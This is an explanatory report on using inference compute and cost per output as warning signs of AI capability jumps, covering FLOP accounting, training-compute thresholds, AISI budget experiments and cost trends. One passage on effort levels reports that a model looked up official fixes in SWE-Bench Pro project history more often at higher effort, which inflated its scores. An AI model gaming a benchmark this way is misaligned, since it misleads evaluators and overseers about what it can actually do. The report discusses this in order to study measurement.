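# Can Reported Compute and Cost per Output Reveal Jumps in AI Capability?

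## What is compute per output, and why might it signal a capability jump?

Compute per output is the amount of computation an AI system performs to produce one reply to one request. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A language model's performance depends both on training, which the developer does once, and on inference, which is running the trained model each time someone makes a request. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more computation per answer, and other developers soon had "reasoning" models of their own. Regulators who look only at training miss this source of ability. Regular reports of how much compute or money goes into each output could help them detect it. A steep rise in either figure might be an early sign that a system can do things it recently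 could not.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model first processes the prompt, which includes the question and any accompanying documents or earlier conversation. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a full pass through the network and is then added to the input for the next pass.

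Many current models generate a lot of text before the visible answer. They use these reasoning tokens to work through intermediate steps, try approaches and check results. Providers usually bill for the tokens but often hide them or show only a summary. A reasoning token takes as much compute to produce as any other token, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and replies with 500 uses as much compute as it would to write a 10,500-token reply.

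Agents can use even more compute per output. In an agent loop, a model uses a tool (to run a program or search the web, for example), reads the result and decides what to do next. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out, and each turn is a separate call to the model. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory, and may also retry failed attempts or run several copies of the model in parallel. Test-time compute is all the compute used at inference on one task, including the hidden reasoning, retries and parallel copies.

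### The two-FLOP rule

A common rule of thumb is that a model uses 2 FLOP per active parameter to process one token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and each active one is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only some of their parameters are active for a given token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts in full the parts that every token passes through, and counts the expert parts in proportion to the share in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so a token takes about 74 billion FLOP, rather than the 1.3 trillion it would take if all the parameters were active.

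*How much energy does ChatGPT use*, an early 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates the compute for a reply from GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high figure. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a reply of 500 tokens (about 400 words) takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the time, could do that in a tenth of a second at its peak speed. Epoch AI guessed that chips serving chatbots run at about a tenth of their peak speed, so the reply would take one chip about a second.

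The rule in this form leaves out the computation needed to process the prompt. Each prompt token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, as each output token does. Processing a 10,000-token document and generating a 500-token answer therefore takes about 21 times as much computation as generating the answer alone.

The simple rule also leaves out attention, which lets each token draw on all the tokens before it. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes it. In a standard model with internal vectors of width d, each token needs about 24d² FLOP per layer for the parameters, plus 4ds for attention over s earlier tokens. The two terms are equal when s is 6d. If d is 10,000, the simple rule leaves out more than half the compute for each new token once the context exceeds 60,000 tokens. Epoch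 AI's energy estimates also rise faster than input length. They are 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query, about 2.5 for one with a 10,000-token input, and almost 40 for one with a 100,000-token input, so an input ten times as long takes about sixteen times the energy.

Both omissions affect agents, since each call may include the whole history of the job again. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed.

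### From one output to a whole task

An output is one reply by a model or product to one request. A task is a whole job, such as fixing a software bug, and it may take one output or thousands. A simple identity connects them:

cost per task = cost per token × tokens per call × number of calls

Tokens per call include hidden reasoning, and each retry or parallel attempt counts as a separate call. Cost can be measured in FLOP or money. Cost per token is an average, because processing input, generating output and reusing cached text have different costs.

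The table applies the identity to GPT-4o, using Epoch AI's assumed 200 billion FLOP per token. It includes only the tokens the model writes, and the reasoning and agent figures are illustrative round numbers.

| Way of working | Tokens per call | Calls | FLOP per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 500 | 1 | 1 × 10^14 |
| Answer after hidden reasoning | 10,500 | 1 | 2.1 × 10^15 |
| Agent fixing a software bug | 2,000 | 200 | 8 × 10^16 |

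The agent uses 800 times as much compute as the direct answer, but only four times as much per output. A ranking by compute per output would put the agent at about a fifth of the reasoning model's level, although the agent used nearly forty times as much compute in total. Anyone collecting these figures has to choose between compute per output and compute for the whole task, and the whole-task figure is more informative for judging capability.

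The three factors also affect one another. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates that the median query to a large, well-run service uses 0.31 watt-hours and that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much. The increase comes partly from the extra tokens and partly from higher energy use per token, because a chip can serve fewer long requests at once.

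What a provider spends to produce an output also differs from the price the customer pays. Epoch AI calculated that generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size, would cost 22 cents in chip rental if the chips ran at full speed. Hosting companies charged $3.50 on average. Competition among those companies probably keeps their margins thin, so Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to chips running far below their peak speed. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a closed model's price covers idle hardware and how much is profit, because the model's size is secret and its maker faces less direct competition.

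Compute per output also differs from the total compute a provider uses to serve all its customers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) separates this total from "inference compute per request". The total rises whenever a service gains users, even if each of them gets the same answers as before. Only the compute used for each request or task bears on what the system can do.

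### Three causes of a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in what a system can do that is large compared with the recent trend, whatever its cause. A capability curve plots performance against the compute, tokens or money spent per task, and helps identify the cause of a jump.

The simplest cause of a rise in compute per output is using more compute with the same model. The developer lets it reason for longer, or the user runs it a hundred times and keeps the best result. The system moves along its existing curve of performance against compute, and the change appears in the identity as more tokens per call or more calls. How much this improves performance varies greatly from task to task.

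Another cause is a model that performs better with the same compute. The whole curve rises, and the compute per task may stay the same or even fall. Prucs and colleagues ran 19 open models on five sets of mathematics and science questions and found that accuracy relative to compute improved steadily across models released between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Their measure (average accuracy divided by the logarithm of the FLOP used) was crude, but the trend is clear enough, and it makes progress hard to infer from compute alone.

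The remaining cause is a better scaffold around an unchanged model. Better tools, memory or division of labour among several copies of the model can turn failures into successes. Compute per task may rise because the new scaffold makes more calls, or fall because a good tool replaces pages of reasoning.

These causes often occur together. A company may release a new model, give it a longer reasoning allowance and launch an agent product built on it in the same week. A compute figure alone can't show how much each one contributed. Compute per output can also rise when the system hasn't changed. Prucs and colleagues found that 97 percent of the models they tested used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. If users start to bring harder problems, average compute per output will go up, and some of the increase will come from failed attempts. The natural solution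 is to measure on a fixed task set, an unchanging collection of tasks that every model attempts, and to record success as well as compute.

### Training compute as a legal signal

Existing laws set thresholds for training compute rather than compute per output. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, still lists the 10^25 threshold, though the Act lets the Commission change it. California's frontier AI law uses 10^26 FLOP, as did US Executive Order 14110 before it was revoked.

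Training compute became the favoured measure because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before anybody uses the model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) approximate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens for some large language models. By that formula, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens. At first, the threshold covered only a small group of models. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

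The Act counts only compute used before deployment. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute the same model uses to do the same work for a customer is not counted.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord described how extra inference compute can substitute for training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ord's rule of thumb treats each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Four tenfold increases in inference are therefore worth 2.8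 in pre-training, and the model performs roughly as if it had been trained with 10^27 FLOP. Without further training, it has overtaken models well above the EU threshold. A user who needs this performance only for a few important tasks could afford a far larger multiplier than one who needs it for everything.

The exchange rate between inference and training compute is the least certain part of the argument. Ord's 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1, and across that range the same 10,000-fold increase could bring the model to anything from 10^26 to 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos more cautiously estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference usually replaces about a 100-fold increase in training, after which the gains level off except in mathematics and coding. Both estimates rely on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that predates the first reasoning models,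 so they provide little evidence about how today's systems convert inference into ability. Ord also acknowledged the plateaus but pointed out that developers were quickly increasing the amount of inference a model could use before reaching them. OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

To fix this, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding inference compute to the total. Under their scheme, a regulator would convert the extra inference into its training equivalent, so a model with 10^24 FLOP of training and a 1,000-fold inference boost would count as a 10^26 FLOP model and come under the EU rules. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also favours including inference in any measure of performance.

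Ord thinks the repair would fail, mainly because the present rules try to separate models that could be dangerous from models that could not. In Ord's words, they regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference compute counted toward the total, a model's classification would depend on how somebody runs it. The same model would fall below the threshold in a chat product that gives short answers and above it when a customer runs 10,000 attempts at each problem. A developer who has just finished training needs to know which duties apply, but could not know the total, because other people would run most of the inference later.

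Ord also considered a two-tier rule that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their later training had equipped them to benefit from heavy inference. This rule would still apply to the model itself, but it is more complicated and loses much of the clarity that made thresholds attractive.

The details of Pistillo and Villalobos's own proposal support part of the objection. They put the normal inference compute of a 10^24 FLOP model at about 10^11 FLOP per request. By the two-FLOP rule, a model with 50 billion parameters uses that much to generate a single token, so an ordinary 500-token answer would exceed the baseline by more than a hundred times. Regulators would need an exact definition of a request before they could apply a legal threshold built this way. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect enforcement to be difficult,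 since hundreds of models have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and a regulator would have to monitor how people run them.

Ord's position softened over the year. In the February essay, Ord wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break" the whole approach. In a revised version from October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote that it complicates matters but that thresholds need not be abandoned. Heavily trained models also gain from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those above the threshold. The milder position is easier to defend, but regulators would still have a less reliable signal and could not directly see the inference compute that made it so.

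### Reporting instead of a threshold

The law could require providers to report compute per output without using that figure to decide which models it covers. In the strongest version of this idea, each provider regularly runs its systems on a fixed set of tasks and reports the success rate and the spending per task, broken down into cost per token, tokens per call and number of calls. It also reports the same breakdown for real use. If success and spending on the fixed tasks rise together along the old capability curve, extra compute is the likely explanation, and anyone with enough money may be able to get the same results from models already on the market. If success rises while spending stays flat, the model or the scaffold has improved. If spending per task in real use climbs steeply between model releases, customers have probably moved to heavier reasoning or to agents, which a training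 threshold would not detect.

Ord's main objection is much weaker here, because a report can describe uses without classifying the object. The scheme would also give regulators figures between model releases, when training compute provides no new information.

This proposal combines ideas from several sources, and nobody uses it today. No law requires these figures as a warning signal, and no company publishes them as one. The focus on compute per request comes from Pistillo and Villalobos. Ord argues for watching inference and suggests that evaluators test models on large inference budgets. Most of the evidence that providers could produce the figures comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys twenty ways to govern AI at the inference stage.

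Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already meter tokens for every request because their billing depends on it, and that they record reasoning tokens separately. Ansari's survey lists this kind of metering as "currently deployable", which means that the underlying technology is in commercial use, but doesn't guarantee that the numbers would be reliable if a provider wanted to mislead. Energy and cost per inference as a governance signal was the only one of the twenty entries to get the lowest rating, "speculative", because no provider offered it and Ansari found no research that developed it. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty. Providers have vast numbers of token counts, but hardly anyone has worked out how to use them as evidence about capability.

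## How much more can a model do when more compute is spent on each task?

Token counts are evidence about capability only if using more tokens lets a model do more. It often does, but the effect ranges from large to negligible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports in *More compute, more capability* that a token budget twenty times larger let the best models handle cybersecurity tasks about seven times as long. It also found that on medical questions, a budget several hundred times the usual one made almost no difference.

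### One long attempt or many short ones

Extra compute can go into one longer attempt, which researchers call serial scaling, or into several separate attempts, which they call parallel scaling.

The simplest serial method is to let the model write more reasoning tokens before it answers. Providers now offer this as a setting. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) counted five or six effort levels on each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. One level, called Ultra, also divides the work among four subagents, so it combines serial and parallel compute.

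An agent can also keep going for more turns, but it eventually fills its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold summarizes or deletes the earlier history so the agent can continue. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports a test of this on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. Without compaction, the model scored 51.4 percent, and about a fifth of the questions took it past its 128,000-token window. With summaries, it ran for 364 steps on average and scored 60.2 percent. Deleting all the earlier tool calls instead raised the score to 67.6 percent, about the same as running several attempts in parallel but with far fewer steps.

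If a model makes k independent attempts at a problem in parallel, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Extra attempts don't help if p is zero, but a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in a hundred.

Something then has to pick out the right attempt, and a poor selection method can do worse than answering once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 cases. When they chose among the three programs by running them on the problem's published examples, 453 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the model itself read the programs and named the best, only 376 were correct, fewer than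 the 419 the same models got right by answering once. Many of the failures occurred because the judging model often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases would have made 61 more submissions correct, enough to beat answering once.

Generating many candidate answers becomes practical when a good automatic check can filter them. Liu and colleagues generated 500 candidate programs for each problem in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and discarded those that failed the sample tests. From the rest, they submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning for each problem, the most the contest allowed, and their total score was high enough for a gold medal.

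Scaffolds can mix the two methods. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a fairly small model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs and developing software exploits. Parallel teams of ten cooperating agents beat independent agents on ten of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Every arrangement used the same amount of compute, so a compute figure alone wouldn't have shown which was better.

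### What a logarithmic axis hides

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose steadily in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that charts like these make disappointing returns look good.

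A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = a + b × log10(compute)

where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. If b is 10, going from 40 to 50 percent takes ten times the compute, and going from 40 to 70 percent takes a thousand times. Progress looks steady while the bill grows exponentially.

Ord compared the o1 chart with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that ran models up to thousands of times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This brute-force method also produced nearly straight lines between success rates of about 20 and 80 percent. The shape of o1's curve therefore couldn't show whether the model was reasoning better or just making more attempts. Ord guessed that o1 did beat brute force, but the chart couldn't confirm this because OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis.

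A few months later, o3 scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, where o1 had scored 32. This result was easier to misread, because the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. The published costs showed that compute explained some of the jump, but not how much, because OpenAI released no results for the two models at the same cost.

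Long agent runs can end up with the same returns on compute as repeated independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that keeping the best of many such attempts raises a system's Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. In long programming contests, coding agents eventually improved at this logarithmic rate, while expert humans improved faster. Splitting the compute budget across separate sessions helped only up to a point. On one packing problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355.

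### AISI's budget experiments

The most careful measurements come from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study by AISI researchers. They ran six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, where agents carry out jobs on a computer's command line
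- SWE-Bench Pro, where they fix problems in real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with specialist questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench, where doctors' marking schemes determine the score for answers in medical conversations

They also drew on earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack. The results cover ten models on the first test and five on the second, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

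Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the puzzles and 100 million on The Last Ones. When an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens on the main benchmarks, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The researchers ran every task on the main benchmarks five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

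The table first shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual published level, or above the top of the range where a range is published. The next column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that together use the same budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | One run → ten runs |
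|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | about 9 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | about 1 | 67% → 70% |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | about 12 | 63% → 65% |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | about 6 | 42% → 61% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 | 50% → 78% |

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of a larger budget, because the usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. Its gain per tenfold increase is not far below FrontierMath's. The starting budget matters just as much for software engineering as a whole. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 percent. The gains on FrontierMath and HLE are less certain, because their margins of error are nearly as large as the gains themselves and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

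McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had flattened by the end of the tested range, meaning they were rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at the limit, so their final scores are lower bounds. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On HLE, when models got no feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The results for SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

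On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Longer runs added little because the models kept returning to the same answer. Ten separate attempts did far better than one, and letting a model revise its answer within a run also helped, with nearly all of that gain coming by the third submission. The gains from extra attempts depend on the scoring, which credits the best answer within a run, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one, and the best run out of ten. A patient given ten different answers would have no marking scheme for choosing the best. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. Scores did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it.

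Feedback on whether each answer was right made the biggest difference on HLE, where repeated submissions added 25 points with it and 9 without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro but had no clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. They generally gained less from parallel attempts than older models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones. The models in the study date from April 2025 to April 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If the pattern has continued, long single runs matter even more now, and tokens per run would be more useful to report than the number of attempts.

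### Longer tasks and faster trends

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI estimated time horizons at an 80 percent success rate on its capture-the-flag puzzles. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same models had a horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million.

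Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8 percent of the puzzles were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets helped new models more than old ones, so they also steepened the trend. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted line rose about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the horizon's doubling time by more than a third. Both figures are imprecise estimates from a statistical fit on one narrow kind of task. Still, an evaluator who kept the old budget would have underestimated both how capable the best systems were and how fast they were improving. Figures for tokens per task in real use would at least show whether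 customers were running agents with far larger budgets than those used in testing.

### Trading inference for training

Ord argued that inference can substitute for training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses more recent public test results to estimate how much inference it takes to make up for less training. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published the analysis. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score.

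Ruiloba Portilla concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude. The estimate is rough, since the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. It nearly matches Ord's exchange rate of 0.7, because 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7.

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree on how far the exchange can go. Ord's example extended it across a 10,000-fold increase in inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off with enough tokens in every release period, and that models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. A lightly trained model would therefore probably stop improving before reaching a 10,000-fold increase, although newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores peak.

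A more basic weakness is that the data compare different models, not one model at a range of budgets, so better training methods may account for part of the difference. The data also count tokens rather than FLOP, although a token from a smaller model takes less compute, and they leave out repeated attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of this kind of evidence, warns against treating such comparisons as a general conversion factor. The comparisons hold only for particular tasks and methods, and only if the smaller model already has some success. The last condition follows from the formula for parallel attempts, in which no number of attempts helps when p is zero.

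DeepSeek trained a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2, called Speciale, with looser limits on the length of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared it with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was generally the stronger model.

| Test | Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Speciale's tokens relative to Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 1.5 times |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.7 times |
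| HMMT November 2025 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 93.3 | 1.7 times |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 84.5 | 83.3 | 2.5 times |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2701 | 2708 | 3.5 times |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.7 | 90.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 2.0 times |
| HLE (specialist knowledge) | 30.6 | 37.7 | 2.3 times |

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite this comparison in *Position* as an example of "inference gain", meaning extra capability from compute at test time. They note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, and argue that this narrows the gap between the best models and the next tier. Speciale did win this way on the four mathematics tests, but it lost on the other four despite using at least twice as many tokens.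 The largest gaps were on the science and specialist questions, which fits DeepSeek's explanation that less training compute had left its model with narrower knowledge. Speciale was also a separately trained variant, so its wins can't be attributed entirely to extra inference.

Extra compute substitutes less well for a stronger model when the two are compared in dollars. Yang and colleagues let five low-cost models use up to four times the budget of a single answer, and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. In mathematics, the best of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, improved from 77 to 87 percent with several attempts. Opus scored 95 percent and cost 10 cents per problem, compared with 18 cents for Flash. On workflows in everyday apps, Opus completed 93 percent and no low-cost model completed much more than half. Flash did beat Opus in programming, but on its first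 attempt, without extra compute. Larger budgets might have closed some of the gaps. However, several of the weaker models failed the app workflows because they couldn't complete the steps of the multi-stage procedure, so their results there reveal little about the value of extra compute.

### When more effort does worse

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at individual tasks rather than averages. They ran eight recent models at several effort settings on mathematics, science, command-line and software tasks, and found that models often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh" solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 73 percent on the same benchmark at its highest setting and 78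 percent at its lowest.

Chance can produce many of these reversals. Suppose a model solves each task 80 percent of the time at one setting and 85 percent at the next. If it tries 100 tasks once at each setting, it will on average solve 17 at the higher setting that it failed at the lower one, and fail 12 that it solved at the lower one, even though its odds are better on every task at the higher setting. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. In published results with four runs per task, they still found losses, but at rates comparable to chance. They therefore call the losses "observed reversals" and don't claim that higher effort systematically lowers the odds of success.

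Their other results suggest that more effort does increase real ability over a wide enough range. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, they estimated the share each model would solve if given two tries at each task. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models tested, would solve 3 percent at low effort and 71 percent at xhigh, for about 15 times the cost. Sol would go from 60 to 80 percent for less than four times the cost. Nearly every model also did better on the mathematics and science questions at its highest setting than at its lowest reasoning setting.

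A more serious problem is that higher effort sometimes led a model to look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's history, which can contain the official fix. Sol looked up that fix on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at xhigh, while its success rate rose from 61 to 77 percent. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59 percent at both settings. The sample was only 44 tasks, and some other models still improved with effort in the corrected version. But someone who saw compute and success rise together on the original test would have wrongly concluded that extra compute had made Sol a better programmer.

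Higher effort also wastes compute on easy work. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. But turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. Without reasoning, Luna made 21.5 model calls per easy task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much. Lowering the effort setting can therefore increase compute per task.

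### Where extra compute pays off

Extra compute improves results most reliably when the increase is large, the model already succeeds some of the time, and it can check its work as it goes. A tenfold increase usually helps in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. A single step up on an effort setting may not improve results at all, and the outcome on any one task is nearly unpredictable. AISI suggests that checking matters most, because an agent can run its code or test an exploit and recover from mistakes, but gets no such feedback when it gives medical advice.

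Results from other fields mostly fit this explanation. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) compares Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, with and without reasoning on 20 groups of questions from teaching exams. Reasoning helped on 18 of them. The other two tested judgement about how to teach, and there the model did slightly worse with reasoning while writing thousands more characters.

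More reasoning doesn't reliably help with perception, either. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the score of an OpenAI model, Sol, from 60 to 74 percent but cut Gemini's from 16 to 8 percent. One possible explanation is that a model that misreads a picture will build on the mistake as it reasons further. Speed matters too. In *LOLPlay* (2026), which has AI agents play the video game League of Legends in real time, none of the three models tested at different effort levels completed more tasks at high effort than at low. The numbers were small (the best model finished 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high), and the test didn't isolate the effect of delay, but long reasoning is an obvious handicap in a game that continues while the model reasons.

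Because of these differences, a regulator should interpret a rise in compute per output according to the type of task. If tokens per task rise tenfold in cybersecurity work, the regulator has good reason to suspect new abilities and to test for them at the larger budget. The same rise in medical advice may be mostly waste. An average over all of a provider's traffic would hide which type of work the rise came from.

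## Has frontier work become more expensive as models improved?

Cost can serve as a warning of new capability only if the two have moved together in the past, and whether they have depends on how cost is measured. The cost of the hardest tasks that models can complete has risen steeply, apparently because those tasks have become longer. As a share of what a person would charge for the same work, that cost seems to have stayed flat. The cost of any fixed level of performance has fallen, by roughly ten times a year on several estimates.

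### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon on software tasks at a 50 percent success rate. These horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined how much this growth had cost. Over seven years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains had offset some of the added cost, but nobody had published how much.

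If the cost per task grows at the same rate as the time horizon, the cost of AI work stays a constant fraction of human wages. If the cost grows faster, part of the increase in time horizon comes from heavier spending, and the newest abilities may be too expensive to use when they first appear.

METR's total spending on each model couldn't settle the question, because METR keeps running its agents well past the point where extra compute stops helping. Ord turned instead to a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task. METR had run each agent once with a large budget, then worked out what its horizon would have been at each lower budget by counting every unfinished run as a failure. If H(C) is the time horizon with a budget of C dollars per task, the implied hourly cost is

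hourly cost = C / H(C)

where the hours are those a person would need. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. The hourly cost is lowest where the curve has a slope of 1, so that 10 percent more money buys a 10 percent longer horizon. Ord called this the sweet spot. Beyond it, returns diminish. Ord defined the saturation point as the place where the slope has dropped to 0.1, and 10 percent more money buys a horizon only 1 percent longer. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, as Ord acknowledged, but the end of each curve would have been a worse choice, because METR had run some models much further onto their plateaus than others.

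A human software engineer on the chart costs about $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more closer to their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation.

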